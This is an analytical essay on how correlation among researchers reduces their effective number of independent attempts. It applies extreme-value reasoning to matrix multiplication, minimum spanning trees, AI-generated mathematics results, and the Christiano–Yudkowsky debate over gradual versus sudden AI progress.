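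Bertalanič and Fortuna start from the formula for averages, so a ceiling on their measure does not imply a ceiling on the record.

Outside help can make progress possible again when a group's own attempts no longer produce anything new. Reinforcement learning cannot improve a model on a problem where every attempt fails, because there is no success to reinforce. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gives guidance on a small number of problems near the limit of the model's ability. Some attempts then succeed, and ordinary training can build on them. This improved the share of problems solved within 256 tries more consistently than ordinary training did. Similarly, a research field might need only a few outside ideas, provided its members can develop them.

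### When copying is worth the loss of independence

All of these results hold the marginal distribution fixed, but people usually copy something because it is good. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, show how to compare the two effects. They assume that the quality of ideas follows a generalized extreme value distribution, a family that includes all three limiting types, with location μ, scale σ and shape ξ. The best of n independent ideas then has a distribution of the same shape, with its location raised to

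μ + σ(n^ξ − 1)/ξ,

or μ + σ ln n when ξ is 0. In the latter case, reducing the number of effective draws to a tenth costs σ ln 10, or about 2.3σ. Copying pays for itself if it raises the average quality of every attempt by more than that without reducing the spread.

The required gain is smaller when results are Gaussian. Reducing θ to 0.1 lowers the expected best of 1,000 draws by only 0.73 standard deviations, to 2.51, so raising the average by 0.73 compensates. Suppose researchers adopt a method that raises the average by 1 and leaves the spread unchanged, but also reduces θ to 0.1. Their expected record is then 3.51, which is higher than if they had all worked independently with the old method, even though they have lost nine tenths of their independent draws. A newcomer using the old method has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of beating them, compared with 1 in 1,001 against an independent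 field.

This result depends on the spread. If the adopted method also reduces the standard deviation to 0.7, the expected record is only 1 + 0.7 × 2.51, or 2.76. The best attempt is then worse than before, even though the average attempt is much better.

Whether sharing a method helps can also depend on the number of draws, n. With an exponential tail and the shared factor for which m is √n, the loss from dependence is (s ln n)/2. If sharing the method raises every result by 3s, the gain outweighs this loss only when the field makes fewer than about 400 draws.

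Language models trained by reinforcement learning show this kind of reversal. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) studied the limits of what models can solve using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries, with k as high as 1,024. According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), that study found that the original model eventually overtakes the trained one as k increases. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a model of 14 billion parameters raised success in a single try by 2.1 percentage points and success in 4 to 16 tries by about 4.8 points, but lowered success in 64 tries from 66.7% to 63.3%.

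The loss can be much larger when a model is trained on its own majority answers. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) tested a method that needs no correct answers because it rewards a model for giving its own most common answer. On one set of competition mathematics problems, success in a single try rose only from 10.4% to 10.8%, while success in many tries fell from 35.5% to 14.9%. By the formula for m, the many tries had been worth about 4.0 independent ones before training and were worth about 1.4 afterward. Differences in difficulty between problems explain part of the gap between these figures and the actual number of tries, but the problems were the same before and after training.

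People face the same trade-off when they use a model to generate ideas. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* describes a study in which ChatGPT could make individual ideas more creative but made them more alike. When participants invented a toy using a brick and a fan, 94% of the ideas from those who used ChatGPT shared overlapping concepts. This may not matter if the aim is one good toy for each participant, but it matters more if a company is looking for the single best toy.

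Building on other people's ideas does not always produce better ones. Girotra and colleagues compared groups that worked together throughout with groups whose members first worked alone and then together. The groups that began alone produced about 28 ideas in half an hour, compared with 12. Judges rated their ideas 4.8 out of 10 for business value on average, compared with 4.5, and their five best ideas 6.0, compared with 5.2. Ideas that built on earlier ones were no better than other ideas. The task was short and the groups had no long history of working together, so an experienced research team might benefit more from building on shared work.

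In the same experiment, the groups that began alone picked what they thought were their five best ideas, and the judges rated these only about 4.6. The model of repeated draws assumes that people recognise the best result and use it. If they don't, some of the undiscovered improvement may already be among the results they have, and more independent draws will help less than the model predicts.

### When researchers crowd around the better ideas

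A similar objection applies even if nobody copies. Researchers may work on similar problems because those problems are more valuable, as the evidence on competition for promising proteins suggests. A newcomer who avoids these problems would then draw from a worse distribution.

The tail determines how much worse an independent newcomer's results can be before the advantage of independence disappears. Suppose again that 1,000 researchers are equivalent to 100 independent ones. With an exponential tail of scale s, lowering all of the newcomer's results by d multiplies the chance of beating the record by e^(−d/s). At d = 2.3s, that chance falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000, and the advantage is gone. With Gaussian results, a disadvantage of only about 0.8 standard deviations has the same effect.

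Having smaller results hurts a newcomer's chances less when the distribution has a heavy tail. If results have a Pareto distribution with α = 2 and the newcomer's are only half as large as everyone else's, the newcomer's chance of beating everyone else falls by a factor of four, from 1 in 101 to 1 in 404. This is still about 2.5 times the chance an equally good newcomer would have of beating 1,000 independent researchers. Working on less promising ideas is therefore easier to justify where results vary enormously, such as in venture capital, than where most serious attempts end up close together.

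### Why newcomers may not remove the shortfall

If unexplored ideas offer good returns, people should notice and pursue them until the extra returns are gone. Suppose that an attempt costs $1 million and each improvement of size s is worth $500 million. With m = 100 and an exponential tail, an independent attempt has an expected value of about $5 million. Newcomers should keep arriving until m reaches 499, when the expected value falls to the $1 million cost. By then they will have raised the record by about 1.6s, which is most of the 2.3s that the field had lost.

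But a potential newcomer would have to know m. Someone who assumed the thousand earlier attempts were independent would put the expected value at $0.5 million and stay away. Seeing the first newcomers' results might not correct this mistake, because the chance that none of the first 50 beats the record is 100/150, or two in three. Observers would often see 50 failures in a row and conclude that nothing better remains.

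Entry by outsiders may work well where they can easily see the opportunity and test ideas cheaply, as in Lakhani's contest. It will work less well where newcomers must first spend years training with the people whose habits they need to avoid.

Newcomers with the same training may share the field's blind spots even if they have never met its members. In the Gaussian one-factor model with 1,000 researchers and ρ = 0.5, a newcomer's chance of beating the field's best result depends on how much the shared factor contributes to their own result.

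| Newcomer's correlation with each existing researcher | Chance of beating the record |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 30 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 78 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,001 |

A newcomer who is half as correlated with the existing researchers as they are with each other keeps a large part of the advantage. The chance of 1 in 30 is higher than the effective number of 56 would suggest, even though 56 independent draws would give the same expected record. If the shared method is poor, the record is low and an independent newcomer can beat it easily. These cases raise the average chance, so newcomers are most useful when the existing researchers have chosen badly.

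The results for AI agents give some guidance on what makes a newcomer different enough. In the teams that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, mixing models from different families raised the ceiling on effective team size, but changing how the agents communicated did not. However, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found diminishing returns from adding agents even in mixed teams. It also found that only diversity among correct lines of reasoning reliably improved performance, so a newcomer whose different approach fails adds nothing to the record.

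### Large advances without long leads

A field's record can rise sharply without putting one researcher far ahead of the rest. With independent draws, a big rise does come with a big lead, because a single draw sets the new record and its owner leads by the full gap to the second-best result. This gap averages s for an exponential distribution. For a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the best of 1,000 results averages 56 and the second-best 28, so the gap averages 28.

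Local dependence can greatly shorten the lead. With θ = 0.1, exceedances come in clusters of about ten on average, so the leader's closest rival is probably a related researcher with almost the same idea. If researchers copy each other exactly, they tie for the record and there is no lead.

A shared method has a similar effect. In the one-factor model with 1,000 researchers and ρ = 0.5, suppose everyone switches to a method whose Z is two standard deviations higher. The record rises by 1.41, but the best researcher's average lead over the second-best stays at about 0.20, because both gain equally from the method. In an independent field, a single draw that raised the record by 1.41 would put the researcher who made it at least that far ahead of everyone else.

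The lead could still be long if one team found the new method and kept it secret. Its length would then depend on how long the secret lasted and how quickly the others could adopt the method, neither of which can be predicted from the effective number of draws.

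## Evidence from long-studied problems, and the dispute over sudden jumps in AI

Researchers usually don't know the best possible result, so they can't tell how far their record falls short of it. Matrix multiplication is now an exception. Specialists refined one method for 35 years, and a proof from November 2026 shows exactly how much improvement they had missed.

### Thirty-five years of small improvements

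Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power that methods can reach or come arbitrarily close to. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

By 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had shown that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is at most about 2.3755. Other researchers later lowered this bound at least seven times, reaching 2.3713 by 2025. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI's collection of AI-generated mathematics included a bound below 2.258 in late September 2026, and that the company released a proof on October 2 that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. On November 24 it released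 a proof that ω equals 9/4, so the bound cannot be lowered further.

The 1990 record was therefore 0.1255 above the true value. The next 35 years of work reduced this gap by about 3%, or 0.0041, to 0.1213. At that pace, closing the remaining gap would have taken about a thousand years. OpenAI's first bound closed 93% of it.

The seven earlier improvements look far more like small changes to one old draw than like independent draws. If draws were spread evenly over the possible exponents, a new record would be equally likely to land anywhere in the remaining gap and would halve it on average. Good methods may be much rarer near the limit, but for seven independent records together to remove only 3% of the gap, the chance of landing within a distance g of the limit would have to fall implausibly fast, roughly like g²⁰⁰.

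### What the barrier theorems ruled out

The shared method is the laser method, which Strassen introduced in the 1980s. It starts from a small calculation that takes unusually little computation for its size. The researcher combines many copies of this calculation into one large one, then sets some of the inputs to zero so that the rest splits into many separate matrix products. All the records from 1990 to 2025 started from a calculation that Coppersmith and Winograd had found, and most of the gains came from analysing larger combinations of it more carefully.

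In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that this exact approach could never reach 2.3725, and that a wide class of variants could never reach 2.3078. Perfecting every one of those variants would still have left almost half of the 0.1213 undiscovered. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams proved a broader theorem, discussed in *Limits on Matrix Multiplication* (2018), that a much more general family of methods cannot bring the exponent down to 2 if it starts from calculations of the Coppersmith–Winograd kind. Alman later put the limit for an even more general family at about 2.168. That is below 9/4, so this limit did not rule out reaching the true value from the old starting point.

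Such theorems apply only to the method they define. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described that year's record as the end of the line for the method, but researchers then found three more improvements by changing the analysis. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) covers one of them. The improvements even brought the exponent below 2.3725, but together they lowered it by only 0.0015.

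A barrier limits a shared method much as the pool size T limits a group of similar searchers, but mathematicians can sometimes prove a barrier rather than only estimate it, as an analyst must with T. Researchers in this field therefore had good evidence by 2015 that they needed a new method, but the records of the next decade still came from the old one.

Herding probably explains part of this, because refining the laser method was much more likely to yield a publishable result than searching for something new. But the problem was also hard. The field had a second school, which followed an approach based on group theory that Henry Cohn and Christopher Umans had proposed in 2003. That approach had given a bound of 2.41 by 2005, but it stalled too.

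### How the new method reached 9/4

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains OpenAI's upper bound, whose new starting point is polynomial multiplication. If one polynomial has *a* coefficients and the other has *b*, multiplying them term by term takes *ab* multiplications. But the product's values at *a* + *b* − 1 points determine it, so *a* + *b* − 1 multiplications are enough. For two polynomials with ten coefficients each, that is 19 multiplications instead of 100.

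In the simplest case, polynomial and matrix multiplication are the same task, since multiplying a number by a polynomial with b coefficients amounts to multiplying it by a row of b entries. The proof starts with large polynomial multiplications, which take little computation, and breaks them into smaller ones until only matrix products remain. Some of these steps yield extra multiplications. For example, one long multiplication contains two shorter ones, in its lowest and highest coefficients, and a limiting argument extracts a third.

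Amanov and colleagues also prove that no combination of these ingredients can bring the exponent below 9/4. In October this was one more barrier for a single method, but the November proof covers every method. According to Maier, it shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n of at least 2, even if additions are not counted. The proof assumes that a faster algorithm exists and uses it to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network is smaller than a separately proved minimum, which is a contradiction.

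The upper bound relies on theory that Strassen published in 1988, an inequality that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, and much older facts about polynomials. Other researchers mastered the proof soon after it became public. Amanov and colleagues extended the result to every field of numbers by October 22, and five days later *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) turned it into an explicit algorithm. Following a proof is much easier than finding one, but their speed still suggests that the main obstacle had been knowing which approach to take. The proof of the lower bound is harder to master, since it takes 111 pages and depends on companion papers that OpenAI released on the same day.

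### Minimum spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) cites work on the problem going back to Otakar Borůvka's paper of 1926. An algorithm has to examine every link, so its running time must be at least proportional to the number of links. By the 1990s researchers had matched this bound with a randomized algorithm. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle came within a factor of the inverse Ackermann function without using randomness. This function grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network anyone could build.

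Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor in November 2026. Scott Aaronson reports in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", and that the model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved that no other deterministic algorithm that works by comparing costs could be faster by more than a constant factor. They did not know how fast it was. The 2026 result implies that it already ran in linear time, so the field had been missing a proof, not a faster algorithm.

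The two fields searched differently. Researchers working on spanning trees tried random sampling, deliberately inaccurate sorting and precomputed decision procedures, and left almost nothing undiscovered. Those working on matrix multiplication concentrated on one method and left 0.12 undiscovered. We would expect this difference if correlated search leaves more undiscovered, but two cases cannot establish that it does, and the spanning tree problem may have been easier.

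### How often AI attempts succeed

Both cases are famous because the AI succeeded, so they are weak evidence about the typical long-studied problem. The matrix result belongs to a collection that OpenAI published in October 2026. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Picking the most impressive outcome from about 4,000 attempts is an example of taking the best of many draws.

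Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count results on 372 of these problems. OpenAI describes 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems it attempted and fully solved about 6%. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took only about three hours of computing by its ChatGPT Pro service. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most came from a single prompt to a single agent.

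*OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of unproved conjectures, notes that reports of AI solutions generally leave out how many problems the AI attempted. Choosing the problems in advance avoids this difficulty. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős before testing any model, picking those that seemed hardest and most interesting. Five models each had one attempt and $300 per conjecture, and had to produce a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four resolved none.

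*OpenProblemBench* (2026) used 82 open problems from the theoretical sciences and had four evaluators judge the answers. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) included 40 problems that people or AI had recently solved, and tested whether agents could solve them without web access. First Proof (2026) gave AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved in at most 12 pages.

| Test | Problems | Share solved |
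|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's release | About 4,000, chosen by OpenAI | 6% in full, 9% including partial results |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 open conjectures | 3% for the best model |
| *OpenProblemBench* | 82 open problems | 14% for the best model |
| *OpenFrontiers* | 40 recently solved problems | 0% to 18%, depending on the agent |
| First Proof | 10 solved problems | 70% for GPT-6 Astra |

The tests differ too much in format and difficulty for close comparison. Some models may have found correct arguments for the Erdős conjectures but failed to write them in a form that passed the computer check. Even so, AI seems to do far better on problems that people have solved than on problems they have tried and failed to solve. This is either because the unsolved problems are hard for everyone or because the models learned researchers' habits from their papers.

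### A stronger searcher or a different one

As with the contest in computational biology, OpenAI's success rate does not separate the effect of the model's independence from the effect of its ability. Suppose that results have an exponential tail with scale s, and that the model makes one draw per problem, independent of everything mathematicians have tried. A 9% success rate then means that the existing records were equivalent to the best of about 10 independent draws if the model's draws are no better than the mathematicians', or about 1,000 if they are better by 4.6s.

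The methods in the proofs give some further evidence. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of OpenAI's 372 groups of results and found that many apply an established method in a new setting. One uses a 1983 theorem about maps that leave no point approximately fixed to settle a question about groups. Another applies a 2009 theorem about circuits to a problem in number theory. A searcher who had not trained in any one field would be more likely to make such connections, but knowing many fields is also a form of strength. Xie's sample also consists of prominent problems, and its judgments of novelty are provisional and came from AI readings.

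Mistaken expectations are easier to attribute to correlation. If everyone tries to prove a false statement, everyone fails, however able they are, so a shared belief acts as a common factor. Most specialists expected ω to be 2. With further attempts, GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the Erdős conjectures, and in two cases, one dating from 1931, the answer was the opposite of what the people who posed the problem had expected. Such beliefs are unlikely to explain most of the successes, since Leech and colleagues classify only 21% of OpenAI's results as counterexamples.

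How much of AI's success comes from searching differently, rather than from being a stronger searcher, probably varies from problem to problem. The upper bound for matrix multiplication looks more like the result of a different search, because its ingredients were old and specialists quickly mastered the proof. The lower bound looks more like the work of a stronger searcher. A better test would sort open problems by how varied the earlier methods were, doing so before any AI attempted them, and then check whether AI succeeded more often where people had relied on one method.

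### Whether crowded fields can jump

Some of the same questions arise in a long-running dispute over whether AI will become extremely powerful gradually or suddenly. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, debated this in 2021.

Christiano argues that progress is mostly gradual in fields that attract a lot of money and people. Many people look for valuable improvements there and soon find the easy ones. A new technology also usually starts out worse than the one it will replace. In a small field, nobody may notice it until it takes the lead, but in a large one, investors fund it well before then, and observers can see it catching up, as with solar power or deep learning. Christiano still put about a 30% chance on the world economy doubling in a single year without first having doubled over four years, and 10% to 20% on the more extreme events that Yudkowsky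 expected.

Yudkowsky replies that investors can only price in opportunities they recognise. Before a decisive insight, nobody knows which neglected approach deserves funding, so most of the money goes to the existing approach. Small startups sometimes beat large companies that had every incentive to do the same thing first. If an AI insight of this kind worked well as soon as someone tried it, the earlier trend would give no warning.

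The disagreement depends partly on where a field begins and ends. When the Wright brothers built their airplane, many people were working on flight, but many of them were building balloons and airships, so flight was a fairly crowded field while powered airplanes were not. Defenders of Christiano's argument can always reconcile it with a surprise by redrawing the boundary afterwards and saying that the new approach had been an uncrowded field.

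The effective number of draws, m, makes this less arbitrary. Christiano's argument depends on m being large, but surveys of a field measure n, the number of people working in it. If ten thousand researchers use one method and ten use another, the field has many researchers but has made very few attempts to find a third method.

### What correlation adds to each side

Correlation among researchers helps Yudkowsky's case because even a crowded field may have left large improvements undiscovered. Matrix multiplication shows that this can happen even when the problem is famous and barrier theorems indicate that the main method is nearly exhausted. The first published bound from the new approach was already far ahead of the old approach.

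The case is weaker evidence against Christiano than it first appears. His claim concerns well-funded fields, and a lower exponent would not have earned anyone much money. Maier points out that the new result does not change practical computing, because it describes how the number of operations grows, not how fast a usable program runs. A mathematical result is also complete once the idea is worked out, whereas a new kind of AI system would still need data, computers and engineering before it outperformed existing ones, giving others time to notice.

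The main argument for Christiano's view is that profit attracts newcomers. If an improvement is worth a thousand times the cost of an attempt, the earlier calculation implies that independent newcomers should keep arriving until m is about 1,000, even if the existing researchers count as only ten independent draws. AI companies compete for prizes of that size. The calculation assumes that newcomers can tell that the field has searched narrowly, but when the prize is large enough, some investors will back unusual approaches without knowing this. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the newcomers are independent. A new company that hires its staff from the leading laboratories, buys the same chips and starts from the same kind of model adds much less to m than one would expect from its budget.

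A model's general ability is also the sum of many parts, whereas the exponent ω is a single number that one insight can change. If a model's ability had a hundred equally important parts, a discovery that doubled one of them would raise the total by only 1%. Many parts could therefore still have large improvements left to find while the overall trend stayed smooth. A sudden jump would require an insight that improved most parts at once, such as a much better way of training.

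AI's record in mathematics illustrates how a smooth trend can coexist with sudden results. OpenAI's model solved five out of ten problems in First Proof's second round and seven out of ten in the third, a smaller gain than the jump seen in matrix multiplication. Because a proof either works or doesn't, moderate gains in a searcher's ability can produce an abrupt advance on a single problem.

Yudkowsky's premise that a crowded field can overlook something important is more plausible when researchers are correlated. Correlation gives less support to the conclusion that AI will change the world suddenly, which also depends on how quickly people can put the overlooked insight to use.

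### Whether AI researchers would supply fresh draws

If AI systems could do research, a company could run a very large number of them at once. This might produce many independent draws in a short time and raise the record sharply, or it might produce many versions of the same attempt.

Suppose a field's record is worth 100 independent draws and results have an exponential tail with scale s. Suppose also that AI researchers make a million attempts, which are no better than earlier ones and unrelated to them. If the million attempts are worth k independent draws, the record rises by s ln(1 + k/100).

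| How the AI attempts depend on one another | Independent draws, k | Rise in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,000,000 | 9.2s |
| Clusters of 100 copies, θ = 0.01 | 10,000 | 4.6s |
| Shared factor, k equal to the square root of the number of attempts | 1,000 | 2.4s |
| Common pool of 200 ideas | 200 | 1.1s |

Even heavy duplication leaves a sizeable rise, as long as the AI attempts differ from what people have already tried.

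Repeated attempts on open problems, however, suggest strongly diminishing returns. Adamczewski and Bloom had GPT-6 Astra try the Erdős conjectures again with larger budgets. The total cost rose from roughly $20,000 for the first run to more than $220,000, and the number of resolved conjectures rose from two to five. The model succeeded in 14 of 20 completed attempts on those five conjectures and in none of 172 attempts on 56 others. By the formula for m, the roughly three attempts per conjecture were worth about 1.1 independent attempts.

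Much of that loss must come from differences in difficulty between the problems. The model did not simply repeat itself, since Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression was that 12 successful attempts on three of the conjectures contained about seven distinct arguments. It tended to find several ways to solve a problem or none. But the cause of the loss makes little difference to predictions of what more copies would achieve.

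Organising the attempts better helps somewhat. In First Proof's test of ten problems, GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36, while a system built on it solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times as much. If attempts were independent and each had a 70% chance of solving any problem, two attempts at each would be enough to solve about nine. But ten problems are too few for a precise comparison.

Adding different models may not help much either. In *OpenProblemBench*, the best model solved 14.0% of the problems on average, and two weaker ones solved 5.5% and 3.7%. If these three had succeeded independently, they would have solved about 18 of the 82 problems between them. All the models combined solved only 13 to 16, depending on the evaluator. The results in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) are slightly more encouraging. Three models with 20 tries each left 20 of 100 questions unsolved, but models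 in an earlier round of tests had solved four of those 20, despite solving fewer questions overall.

A new model therefore seems a better source of fresh draws than more copies of an old one. OpenAI's October release was close to a new model's first pass over 4,000 problems, and it produced hundreds of results. If the Erdős conjectures are any guide, a second pass by the same model would produce far fewer. Large numbers of AI researchers might then bring a burst of discoveries each time a sufficiently different model appeared, with slower progress in between. If developers released slightly different models every few months, the bursts would be small and frequent, and progress would look gradual, as Christiano expects. A model that approached problems very differently could produce a larger jump.

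Research on AI itself is also limited by computing power, unlike most of mathematics. Testing an idea often requires training a model, so a million AI researchers who share the same computers cannot make a million serious attempts. The number of draws would then depend on computing power, and more researchers would help mainly by improving the choice of which ideas to test. If they were copies of one model, they would probably keep choosing the same kinds of idea.
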